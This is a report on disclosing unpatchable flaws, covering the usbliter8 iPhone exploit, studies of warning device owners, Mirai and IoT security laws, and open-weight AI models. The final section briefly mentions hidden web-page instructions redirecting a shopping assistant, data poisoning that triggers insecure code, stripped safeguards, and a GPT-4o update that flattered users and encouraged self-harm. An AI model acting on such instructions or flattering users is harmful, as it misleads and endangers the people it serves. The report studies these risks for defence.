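Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, called the release of usbliter8 a critical escalation. Before the release, an attacker had to be able to find and exploit the flaw independently. The consultancy argued that afterwards anybody who could follow instructions could attack a phone at a repair shop, in the post or at a border. Such a person could indeed start modified software on the phone, but would still need the passcode or another flaw to read most of the data.

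Paradigm Shift said it wanted to document the danger of such hardware flaws and show that even recent boot ROMs have them. It may also have had a commercial motive, since a famous exploit is good advertising. According to *Usbliter8 Breaks the iPhone XS and 11 and Apple Cannot Patch It*, a post on the personal blog Hacking Passion, the company sells exploits to defence and police customers and had never published research before. Publication also gave independent researchers an exploit that such customers might otherwise have had to themselves.

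The case for secrecy was weak in 2019 because Apple's patch had already pointed researchers to the flaw. Malwarebytes thought forensic companies, surveillance companies or criminals might already be using it. But owners needed only a list of affected models and advice about passcodes, which axi0mX could have provided without releasing any code.

Publishing the exploit helped research, but it was not urgent. Code for a permanent flaw stays useful for as long as researchers can buy the old phones, so a few months' delay would have done little harm to their work. A finder could use that time to get a list of models from the maker, and perhaps a defence like the one in iOS 14. If the maker had produced neither by an agreed date, the finder could publish anyway.

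Releasing a limited exploit does not gain much time. Elcomsoft found that Paradigm Shift's code could start modified software only in an awkward way that did not suit Elcomsoft's tools. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), published 27 days after the original, provided a free extended version for the A12 that can read and write the phone's memory and works with standard restore software. The company said it published early to keep developers from building incompatible tools.

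The age of the phones made a bigger difference than coordination did. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 when checkm8 came out. The newest iPhone that usbliter8 affects went on sale in April 2020, more than six years before the exploit was released. If phones last four years on average and owners retire them at a steady rate, about a fifth of those sold that month were still in use by then. usbliter8 probably put fewer people at risk for this reason alone, although some of the affected iPads are newer.

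### What an owner should do

The iPhone 12 and later models are safe from both exploits. Whether an older phone is worth replacing depends on who might get hold of it.

For an ordinary user, attacks over the internet are a much greater danger. Axios' *iPhone spyware is everyone's problem now* (2026) reported in March that criminals were using iPhone spyware of a kind once used mainly by governments. One such tool, DarkSword, infected phones that visited a malicious website. According to AppleInsider, Apple had patched the flaws behind it by 11 February, so installing updates would have protected people from DarkSword, though no update can protect them from usbliter8. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reported that affected chips could still run Apple's latest iOS that June. An owner can reasonably keep such a phone until the updates stop.

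Someone who fears theft should set a long passcode of letters and numbers, as Trail of Bits recommended in 2019, because an attacker who got past the Secure Enclave's limits would still have to guess it. axi0mX did not expect checkm8 to help thieves who lacked the PIN, according to Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (2019). Owners should also erase an old phone before selling it or putting it in a drawer, where its theft would go unnoticed.

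Travellers whose phones may be seized have the best reason to buy a newer model. A strong passcode is little help if border officials can force them to reveal it, because an examiner who has the passcode can use the exploit to copy almost everything on the phone. These travellers should carry a phone with as little data on it as possible and switch it off before the border. If officials take the phone out of sight, the owner should force a restart with the buttons before typing the passcode, since modified software could record what is typed. The restart cannot show whether anyone copied data, so the owner should also use another device to change the passwords for important accounts.

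A newer phone that is safe from one boot ROM exploit may still be vulnerable to a later one. In 2019 Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. The advice was sound and protected them from checkm8, but usbliter8 works on every model Trail of Bits listed. People at high risk should therefore check for new boot ROM flaws before each sensitive trip, even if they bought their phone to avoid an earlier one.

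## Getting owners to isolate, replace or return devices

The case for publishing an unpatchable flaw depends heavily on how many owners act on the warning. Several research teams have measured this by warning some owners and comparing them with owners who received no warning.

### What owners can do and who pays

Disconnecting the device from the internet is usually the cheapest step, if its owner can manage without remote access. A firewall that blocks only the traffic an attack needs is less drastic, but it works badly against attacks that use ordinary commands.

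If an owner cannot shut the machine down, monitoring can alert them to an attack, though it does not stop one. Replacing the device removes the flaw if a model without it is on sale. In a recall, the maker takes the product back and usually provides another.

| Action | Who usually pays | How to tell whether it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting | The owner, who loses remote access | The device stops answering internet scans |
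| Filtering | The owner or the internet provider | A harmless test message from outside gets no reply |
| Monitoring | The owner, for as long as the device is in use | The owner notices a rehearsed attack |
| Replacing | The owner | The old model disappears from the owner's equipment list |
| Recalling | The maker | The maker counts the serial numbers of returned devices |

The owner who pays to replace a device is often not the person who benefits. A hijacked home router may still work well enough for its owner, while fraud that passes through it harms people elsewhere.

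### Emails to the operators of exposed equipment

In January 2016, Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested warnings about a problem that no patch could solve (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Internet scans had found 45,770 industrial control devices that anybody could reach and whose protocols had no built-in check on who was sending commands. The practical remedy was to take the devices off the public internet or restrict access.

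*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes how researchers looked up the address where each network's operator receives abuse complaints and randomly divided these contacts into groups. A control group of 657 contacts received nothing. Three groups of 413 received emails of different lengths, and the researchers tried to reach the rest through national computer emergency teams or US-CERT. They then scanned the devices every day for two weeks.

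After two days, 6.8% of the contacts who had received a detailed email had secured at least one device, compared with 1.7% of the group assigned to national teams and 1.0% of the group left to US-CERT. After two weeks, the rate for detailed emails was three times the control group's. But even with the most successful emails in this test and a parallel one on misconfigured firewalls, at most 18% of contacts acted, about 11 percentage points more than without a notice.

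Most contacts who acted secured only some of their devices. A month later the team sent a second email to half of those who had done nothing, and it made no difference. Many contacts may have been the wrong people to ask. For example, five recipients of the detailed email were responsible for devices using a power-grid protocol, and all five were internet providers. None of those devices was secure ten days later.

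The US-CERT group did no better than the control group. Li suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the warnings, and one national team said it had received nothing from the agency. Finders should therefore ask both makers and coordinators whom they have told.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran a similar experiment that winter on 44,790 vulnerable websites. They randomly divided the sites into five equal groups, kept one as a control, and tried to reach each of the others through a different channel: standard email addresses, the domain's registered contact, the hosting company or a coordinator.

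Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, and their owners could install an existing update. After about a month, between 25.1% and 26.5% of the notified WordPress sites no longer had the flaw, compared with 23.3% of the control group. The emails had little effect because many owners were updating anyway.

The other 925 sites had individual flaws with no ready-made update. Only 2.2% of the control group for these sites fixed the problem, compared with 8.6% to 16.8% of the notified groups. The gap looks slightly inflated, because nine notified sites shared a script and a single repair fixed them all. Flaws that cannot be patched are more like these than like the WordPress flaws, because a routine update won't remove them for owners who haven't heard about them.

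Delivery was the biggest problem. The team sent 35,832 reports, and recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8%). Once a recipient opened a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. The five largest hosting companies, responsible for 2,082 of the sites, did not open any.

Mistrust makes this worse. Li found that German and Dutch translations of the firewall warning worked less well than the English version, apparently because some recipients did not expect an American university to write to them in their own language and suspected a scam. A public advisory can help because a suspicious owner can check the email against it. Finding the right address is still difficult, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes the challenge researchers face in reaching so many different owners reliably.

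### Restricting a customer's internet connection

Internet providers know who their customers are and can make a warning very hard to ignore. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider could move a customer into a "walled garden", a network that allowed access to only 41 websites, including online banking and webmail. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice about the infection.

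The researchers randomly assigned 40 customers to the walled garden and 40 to an email with the same advice. Another 43 received no notice for 14 days. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), the same team later studied customers whose devices had a flaw instead of an infection. The devices ran services that attackers could use to flood other people's computers with traffic.

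| Treatment | Mirai infection gone after 14 days | Exposed service gone |
|---|---|---|
| Walled garden | 92% of 40 customers | 87% of 247 customers |
| Email only | 77% of 40 | 75% of 169 |
| No notice | 74% of 43 | 53% of 1,000 |

In the Mirai experiment, the walled garden did significantly better than no notice, while the email had no measurable effect. The groups were small, so the team could have missed a modest benefit from email.

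Clearing a Mirai infection does not remove the flaw that let it in. Mirai normally runs in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off and on clears it. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six were infected again within 48 minutes, one of them in under two minutes. The 92% therefore measures how many infections disappeared, and is weak evidence of how many devices were still vulnerable.

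Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 said they had changed a password, and only one reported updating a device's built-in software. The provider's records show that roughly a third of the customers in the walled garden had run a virus scanner on their computer, which could not remove malware from a camera. Many of them also unplugged something. This is encouraging for flaws that cannot be patched, because unplugging the right device works even if its owner misunderstands the problem.

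Reinfection was also rare, with the infection reappearing over five months among 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had restricted in an earlier phase. But most devices in the control group, whose owners had received no warning, also stayed clean for at least three weeks after the experiment. Çetin and colleagues could not explain this, so the low reinfection rate is weak evidence that the notices led people to remove the flaw.

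The later study is more useful because it measured the exposed service itself. It was a natural experiment in which the provider's ordinary routine assigned customers to treatments largely by chance, since the provider sent notices for these flaws on one day a week and could hold at most 100 customers in the walled garden. The researchers counted a service as gone if it did not appear in any scan during January 2018.

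The 53% figure for customers without a notice overstates how many made repairs. Nearly 30% of these customers had appeared in only one scan, perhaps because a laptop briefly joined a friend's network. If all of those cases ended without a repair, excluding them lowers the rate to about a third. Devices that were always exposed were also more likely to be in the report on the day the provider chose customers to notify, so the notified groups contained more of the persistent cases. The walled garden's real advantage was therefore probably larger than the difference shown in the table.

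However, restricting customers causes problems for both them and the provider. About half of the customers restricted in the Mirai study called the provider's help desk, and some could not work from home. The provider has little reason to expand the scheme because it pays for the extra staff while others get most of the benefit. In the later study, 16% of notified customers did not want to change how they used their device. A provider that restricts customers over an unpatchable flaw should at least tell them which device to unplug, which the provider in the Mirai study could not do.

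### Recalling insulin pumps

Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm pumps deliver insulin under the skin and communicate by radio with blood-glucose monitors. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference that an attacker could send commands to a pump like his own. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts presented more weaknesses in 2018. Wired reported in July 2019 that they had then built a phone app that could control the pumps and shown it to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials.

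In June 2019, Medtronic recalled insulin pumps that the FDA said the company was "unable to adequately update" with any software or patch, as Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* reported. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) listed the affected models and told patients to switch to a safer one. A nearby attacker could change a pump's settings or stop the insulin, according to the American Hospital Association (2019), and either could make a patient dangerously ill. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients.

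Medtronic had identified about 4,000 American patients who might be using the pumps, and was looking for more through its distributors. The recall avoided several problems that had made the email campaigns fail. Medtronic knew who many of the patients were, their doctors could explain the danger, and patients did not have to find a safer model themselves. The maker of a cheap router rarely knows who bought it, and the owner has no one like a doctor to explain the danger.

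The 4,000 is the number of patients Medtronic had located, so it does not show how many pumps were returned. Some patients may have wanted to keep theirs. Medical Xpress' *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019) mentions people who had built their own automated insulin systems, which need a pump that other equipment can control. A more secure replacement might not allow that, so returning the pump could mean giving up a treatment they relied on.

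### Ordering agencies to remove old equipment

CISA's order to US civilian agencies about unsupported edge devices, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, dates from February 2026. Besides routers and firewalls, it covers switches and wireless access points, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports. The deadlines run from the date of the directive, according to Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*:

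- Within 3 months, agencies list their unsupported devices.
- Within 12 months, they remove those that had already lost support.
- Within 18 months, they replace all the unsupported devices they have identified.
- Within 24 months, they have a continuous process for finding more.

Agencies also have to update supported devices immediately if these are running outdated software and a supported version exists.

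By early December 2026 only the first deadline had passed, so it was too soon to judge whether agencies would remove the equipment on time. An agency's own list is weak evidence because staff can overlook a router in a branch office. CISA could check the lists against independent scans of each agency's internet addresses.

Unlike advisories about particular flaws, the directive has the big advantage of requiring agencies to replace an unsupported router even if no official list of vulnerable models includes it. This matters because Tay and colleagues found hundreds of cases that makers had never disclosed. But the directive does not cover a controller deep inside a plant, or a device that has a flaw in its silicon but is still supported by its maker. Agencies also have to pay for new equipment, which a small business with the same router may not be able to afford.

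### Measuring whether a disclosure worked

A finder should count the exposed devices before publishing, because that number is hard to reconstruct later. A comparison group is just as important. In the Mirai experiment, 77% of infections disappeared after an email and 74% disappeared without one, so the email would have looked like a success if there had been no comparison group.

Finders can create a comparison group and still inform every operator. Before going public, they could privately warn a random half of the affected operators and tell the others two weeks later. The control groups in the experiments on industrial devices and websites were also informed in the end. The delay gives the secret more time to leak, and the finder should skip it if attackers are already using the flaw.

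The harm model used earlier gives a rough standard for success. If owners respond at once and publicity makes attacks no worse, the threshold for controllers is 47% at RAND's rediscovery rate and 9% at the higher rate of 0.5 a year. The best emails to operators gained about 11 percentage points, and many of those operators secured only some of their devices. That gain might just be enough at the higher rate, but it is far too small at RAND's. If publicity triples the harm, the thresholds rise to 82% and 70%, and even the walled garden did not have that large an effect.

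A scan cannot show why a device has stopped answering. The device may be behind a new firewall, or its owner may have switched it off for the weekend. A short survey of owners can help explain such disappearances. Scans also miss equipment that nobody thought to look for. Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues point out in *Exposed Infrastructures* that earlier searches for industrial systems overlooked the remote management devices used in buildings, dams and solar plants, because these devices do not use the protocols the searches tested.

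Internet scans are no use for flaws that attackers exploit from close by, such as those in the insulin pumps. The best measure is the number of vulnerable devices the maker has collected, as a share of those still in use. Collecting them matters because an owner who replaces a device may sell the old one to somebody who never saw the warning. Researchers should therefore also check whether shops and second-hand sites still offer the affected models. They should repeat the count a year later, because owners may have plugged some devices back in by then.

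## Obliging makers by law: Mirai and consumer devices

Most owners don't act on warnings, and the maker of a cheap camera or router loses little when criminals use it to attack someone else. After such attacks in 2016, lawmakers in the United States and Europe began to set security rules for manufacturers. The rules mostly apply to devices not yet sold, so they do little to protect vulnerable devices already in people's homes.

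### How Mirai spread

In 2016 the Mirai malware combined cameras, digital video recorders and home routers into a botnet, a group of infected devices under one operator's control. The operator used it for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to a target until it can no longer respond to real visitors.

Each infected device contacted random internet addresses and looked for Telnet, an old system for controlling a machine with typed commands. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten combinations of username and password from a list of 62 factory settings. If one worked, a separate program logged in and installed the malware. If each combination was equally likely to be tried, Mirai would get into a device that still used one of them on about one visit in six. Mirai could still spread at that rate because infected devices kept scanning.

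In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues measured the botnet's spread by monitoring 4.7 million mostly idle internet addresses. They could recognize Mirai's scans by a quirk in how the malware wrote them. The botnet emerged on 1 August 2016, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute and about 64,500 after 20 hours. In September it had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, two-fifths of them in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

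On 21 September the botnet hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's website, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. It also attacked the French hosting company OVH. On 21 October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or PayPal. The attacker was probably targeting online games, since the same botnet was attacking PlayStation and Xbox services that day. Only 71% of the addresses in the Dyn attack matched known Mirai infections, so other devices may have taken part.

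### After the source code came out

Mirai's author published its source code on a hacker forum on 30 September, three weeks before the Dyn attack. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, and different groups attacked Krebs and Dyn. Botnet operators also attacked one another's servers.

At first the release increased the number of attackers much more than the number of infected devices, because the new operators were competing for the same cameras and routers. Infections rose sharply only in late November, when one version added an exploit for a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The total briefly reached 600,000, and many Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections.

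Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically, and it patched them soon afterwards. By 10 December, the European networks that had suddenly appeared among the worst affected were no longer there. Most of the devices that Mirai had infected through factory passwords received no such update.

### Why many devices could not be fixed

Security researchers found that recorders and cameras built on components from the Chinese company Hangzhou XiongMai had a Telnet password written into the firmware. The settings page changed a different password, so an owner could follow the usual advice to change the password and still be exposed. XiongMai announced a recall of some products sold in the United States, but other companies had sold its components under their own names.

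A new firmware version could have removed the fixed password, but many devices could not update automatically. It was also hard to tell who should write the update. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type, model or maker behind only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected addresses. Owners had little reason to look for an update, because an infected camera usually kept working and had no screen to show a warning.

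Infections nevertheless fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The largest drop was at Telefónica Colombia, where the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% in five months. Owners are unlikely to have repaired that many devices so quickly, so the operator probably intervened, perhaps by blocking Telnet traffic. Operators can also quarantine infected customers, but neither measure removes a device's fixed password.

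### How Mirai became a reason for legislation

California acted first. Its governor signed two matching bills on 28 September 2018, and the Office of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018) gave Mirai as an example of what they were meant to prevent. The announcement blamed default passwords for letting malware infect millions of devices, and pointed out that the owners pay the electricity bill for the attacks. ("IoT" stands for Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with an internet connection.)

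Representative Robin Kelly, who introduced the federal bill with Will Hurd, told the House that a 2017 hearing on connected devices was "largely held in response to the Mirai botnet", according to the Congressional Record's *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* (2020). Kelly added that the federal government was buying these devices without a security standard for them. The British government also cited Mirai when it announced that its own rules had taken effect on 29 April 2024.

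The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, so its aims go well beyond botnets. The four laws differ most in what they require after the sale:

| Law | Default passwords | Contact for reports | Support period | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB-327, from January 2020 | A unique password, or one the owner must set before first use, counts as reasonable security | No rule | No rule | No amount stated |
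| US federal Act of 2020 | Government standards on identity management | Guidelines for agencies and their suppliers | Standards on patching, but no minimum period | Agencies may not buy or use the device |
| UK regime, from April 2024 | Unique to each device or chosen by the owner | Required, with expected response times | The maker chooses a minimum and must publish it | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
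| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from December 2027 | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | Required, with a coordinated disclosure policy | Five years, or less if the product's expected life is shorter | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

### Passwords and purchasing rules in the United States

California's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires makers to include "reasonable" security features suited to the device and the information it handles. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, the law's password options give makers a safe way to comply, though the law does not expressly ban every shared password.

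The law excludes companies that only buy finished devices and put their own brand on them. This is a large gap, because the company whose name is on the box may be the only one a Californian buyer or official can find. Only the state attorney general and local public lawyers can enforce the law, so owners cannot sue under it.

The federal *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* relies on the government's power as a customer. It required the standards agency NIST to write security rules for connected devices that federal agencies own or control. Since December 2022, an agency has had to refuse a device if the agency's chief information officer finds that using it would prevent compliance with those rules. The agency can make an exception for national security or research, or if it secures the device in another effective way.

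That last exception makes sense for a device that nobody can patch, because an agency may be able to isolate it. But the law sets no rules for cameras sold to households. It helps households only if makers use the same improved design for all their customers.

### Support dates and reports of attacks in Europe

The British rules require makers to tell researchers how to report a flaw and when to expect a reply. Makers must also publish the date when security updates will end, and they cannot later move it earlier. They can choose a very short support period, but buyers can at least compare it with a competitor's.

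The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to handle a product's vulnerabilities for at least five years if people are likely to use it for at least that long. A five-year period would still have ended long before many of D-Link's old routers went offline.

The EU law's reporting duties already cover products sold before its main rules begin. The main rules will apply to those products only if somebody substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and more detail within 72. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do.

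This duty could help owners of unpatchable devices, because a maker can no longer lawfully stay silent about an attack, even if it has no repair to offer. The duty does not apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has yet exploited.

Many security specialists objected to this duty while the law was being negotiated. They feared that governments would stockpile unpatched flaws, which spies could use and thieves could steal. This concern is strongest for flaws that will never be patched, since the information stays useful as long as the devices are in use. However, the duty starts only when attackers already have an exploit, and the early warning need not include one. A maker should send the product names and the mitigation first.

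### More makers now accept reports

*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), published by the IoT Security Foundation, tracks how many makers of popular connected products have a public way to receive vulnerability reports. The share rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025, when 199 of 491 makers had one. Only 136 of those also gave the expected timescales that the British rules call for.

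The British rules probably contributed to the increase. Some new policies mention them, and the share rose by almost 12 percentage points in the year the rules took effect. But the 2023 figure was unusually low because the researchers had just added many makers, so part of the increase may come from changes in the sample.

Popular products did better than the market as a whole. The researchers listed the makers of up to 15 leading products at each of several large retailers and combined the lists:

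| Retailers' location | Products whose maker had a policy, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Rest of Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |

The American figure rose most, although no American law required consumer device makers to have such a policy. Makers may have adopted one policy for all their markets, in which case British law also helped buyers abroad. The researchers also changed their method. They counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only 15 in 2025, so the later sample may have contained a larger share of well-known brands.

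Six of the 15 makers on Amazon's British site still had no policy more than a year after the rules took effect. Only 16 of the 68 makers new to the 2025 survey had one. Panesar and colleagues suggest the worst problems are now among the many small brands that sell less.

A policy is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that a maker repairs anything. XiongMai passed both parts of the 2025 test. D-Link and Netgear also had policies, and both have left many old routers unpatched. Peloton, which makes connected exercise bikes, met its reporting service's recommended response times in only 11% of cases. Still, a finder now has somewhere to send the report and a dated message to show a regulator.

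### Botnets after the password laws

Botnets have grown far larger since these laws began. In late 2025 the internet security company Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. It came from two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf. Aisuru was built on Mirai's published code.

This does not prove that the password rules failed. Faster home connections let each device send more traffic, and the newer botnets did not depend on guessing passwords. Aisuru's operators exploited software flaws, and in April 2025 they broke into the server that delivered updates for Totolink routers. Kimwolf infected about two million devices, many of them cheap Android television boxes that accepted commands without any password. A ban on shared passwords does not by itself cover a device that has none, though a broader rule, such as California's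 requirement of "reasonable" security, might.

Antonakakis and colleagues predicted that attackers would move on to software flaws once makers stopped using default passwords. Makers therefore need a secure way to deliver updates, because a hijacked update server can infect the customers who keep their routers up to date.

Old devices will also remain in use for years. If connected devices last seven years on average, the simple model used earlier implies that about 69% of those in British homes in April 2024 were still there in December 2026. The EU's cut-off will take longer to have an effect. Shops can still sell a product after 11 December 2027 if it reached the EU market before that date, even if it doesn't meet the new design rules.

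### Objections over cost, imports and enforcement

Makers say that strict rules can be expensive or impossible to follow. Makers and retailers opposed the first version of SB-327 as overly broad and burdensome, and legislators revised it heavily, according to Keller and Heckman's *California Enacts First IoT Cybersecurity Law*. The password requirement that remained should cost little, since a maker can print a different password on each label or ask the owner to choose one. Providing updates for years costs much more, particularly for a company that makes a small, one-time profit on each camera.

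A more recent Californian bill, SB 898, shows how hard it is to legislate on support. It would have required makers to publish a support period of at least five years and to warn owners six months before support ended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Connected consumer products* (2026) cited a study of 184 products in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that nearly 89% of the products' web pages did not state how long updates would last.

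Industry groups objected that a maker might lose a supplier or discover a technical obstacle years after releasing a product. The bill's author replaced the five-year minimum with a period based on what consumers could reasonably expect, given the product's price and advertising. Another amendment let a maker shorten the period it had promised for unforeseeable reasons beyond its control, such as bankruptcy or a fundamental security problem that it could not reasonably remedy. That is fair to a maker that cannot repair a chip, but the owner still has to pay for a replacement.

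SB 898 would also have helped some people who already had unsupported devices. A business that leased out a router, for example, would have had to replace it for free after support ended, if a comparable model was reasonably available. An internet provider can do this more easily than a camera maker because it knows where its routers are. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026) records no later action.

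Imports are a harder problem. On Walmart's website, Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name, and another connected product whose brand's site appeared to sell only trousers. Regulators cannot easily fine an unidentified company. The British and EU laws partly address this by giving importers and retailers duties too. Regulators can locate a large retailer, which also has a reputation to protect, and three British retailers reached 100% in the 2025 survey. These duties work less well when an overseas seller posts the device straight to the buyer.

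A country's rules also cannot protect it from devices in other countries. Mirai's infections were concentrated in South America and Asia, while half of its targets were in the United States. A maker may respond to the rules by improving the model it sells everywhere, but it can also keep selling the older design in countries without such rules.

There is little public evidence of enforcement. The British regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a maker to comply, stop sales or recall a product, and can prosecute one that ignores the order, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations*. But OPSS lists its published actions from October 2025 under only two headings, construction products and product safety, as it did for the previous six months. Neither heading is specific to connected devices, though OPSS may have issued private warnings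 or listed cases under product safety. There also appear to be no publicly reported cases under SB-327.

### Using the laws when no patch is possible

A finder should check whether the maker has broken a specific rule, because regulators cannot always act on the flaw itself. In Britain, a router can have the unique password, reporting address and published support date that the rules require and still contain a flaw in its silicon. The regulator can order a recall only when the rules have been broken, so it may have no grounds to recall that router. The finder has a stronger complaint if the maker promised updates until 2029 and has refused to write a patch that is possible.

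From December 2027, the main EU rules will go further by letting authorities order the withdrawal or recall of a product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk, in some cases even if it meets every requirement. The authorities will need evidence of the danger to people or essential services, so the finder should send them the affected models, an estimate of how many are in use and any sign of attacks. For a device sold before December 2027, the finder can already report evidence of attacks to the maker and the national response team at the same time, which starts the maker's 24-hour deadline and leaves a record that the maker knew about the attacks.

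## Reporting flaws in released AI model weights

Nobody can take back an AI model's weights (its trained parameters) once thousands of people have downloaded them. If somebody later finds a flaw, the developer can release a corrected version, but people can still use the old one.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew and one it could not

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through the company's servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights that August. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI had no reliable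 way to stop them from using the copies or passing them on.

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and filter the model's inputs and outputs. But someone who has the weights can run the model without those filters, or retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of text models with disabled safeguards.

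Open weights are unusual under the five questions used earlier to diagnose a flaw, because anyone can rewrite their own copy without a signing key, which is impossible with a boot ROM. But a patch is hard to write and deliver. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains that quick corrections to a model are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but expensive. Even then, no established channel delivers the new version to people running the old one, some of whom are offline. Others have adapted their copy, and the correction may break what they have built.

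### Who is in danger from the flaw

Some flaws harm the people who use the model. A seller could hide instructions in a web page that make a shopping assistant buy a more expensive product. Someone who tampered with the training data could make a model write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. Users have good reason to replace such a model, as owners of a vulnerable router do, and those who replace it are safer.

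Other flaws let the user harm someone else, for instance by getting the model to explain how to make a weapon. Zingg and colleagues point out that an attacker has no reason to install a fix for such a flaw. Honest users who install it protect nobody, because they were not going to misuse the model.

The comparison with ageing devices fails when the attacker owns the copy of the model, because a warning to owners cannot take it away from the attacker. A hijacked router also harms strangers, but its owner is not the criminal, so persuading the owner to unplug it stops the criminal from using it.

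### Whether old copies disappear

Unlike routers, model weights do not wear out, so an attacker's copy would have a retirement rate close to zero in the harm model used earlier.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary users. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models, and many people leave it open to the internet by mistake. The team scanned for these servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 internet addresses, with at most 16,821 active on one day. Models listed as "llama3" and "mistral" appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. The median model name appeared on only 18 days, so at least on exposed servers, many models do fall out of use. The file behind a name may have changed during the study, and the scans could not detect models on private computers.

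Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners updated Ollama itself, which can be patched like other software. For five known flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had a fixed one by the end of the study. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scans, so the rate among those that remained was higher, but no more than about 8%. The vulnerable share of all servers still fell sharply for some flaws because new servers ran newer software, a change that could be mistaken for patching in the totals. Owners who ignore a simple software update are unlikely to look for corrected weights.

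*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosted services kept using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones came out, and suggests that they preferred a version they had already tested. Models can also stay in use after their security problems are known. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models and found 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 software repositories, even though security advisories were available.

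Downloads of a released model slow over time. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) fitted a curve that levels off to the downloads of several DeepSeek models and attributed the slowdown to the arrival of better models. The slowdown limits the number of new copies but doesn't remove existing ones.

An old model becomes less attractive to attackers, who can switch to a better one. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. A weakness in one model may therefore matter less after a year or two, while the overall danger from open models keeps growing.

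### Separating a flaw from a capability

Flaws in AI models are often harder to specify than a defect in one version of a router, because the same weakness can appear in many models and in many variations. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares how security teams test AI systems and ordinary computer systems. It recommends borrowing a distinction from the public vulnerability catalogues, so that an unpatchable weakness counts as a class and each working example in a particular system counts as a separate vulnerability.

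They compare such weaknesses with Spectre, where companies have blocked particular attacks without removing the cause. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model mislabel it, and have made little progress on a general fix. Developers who build a product around such a model can still limit the damage, for example by not letting the product act on a single image.

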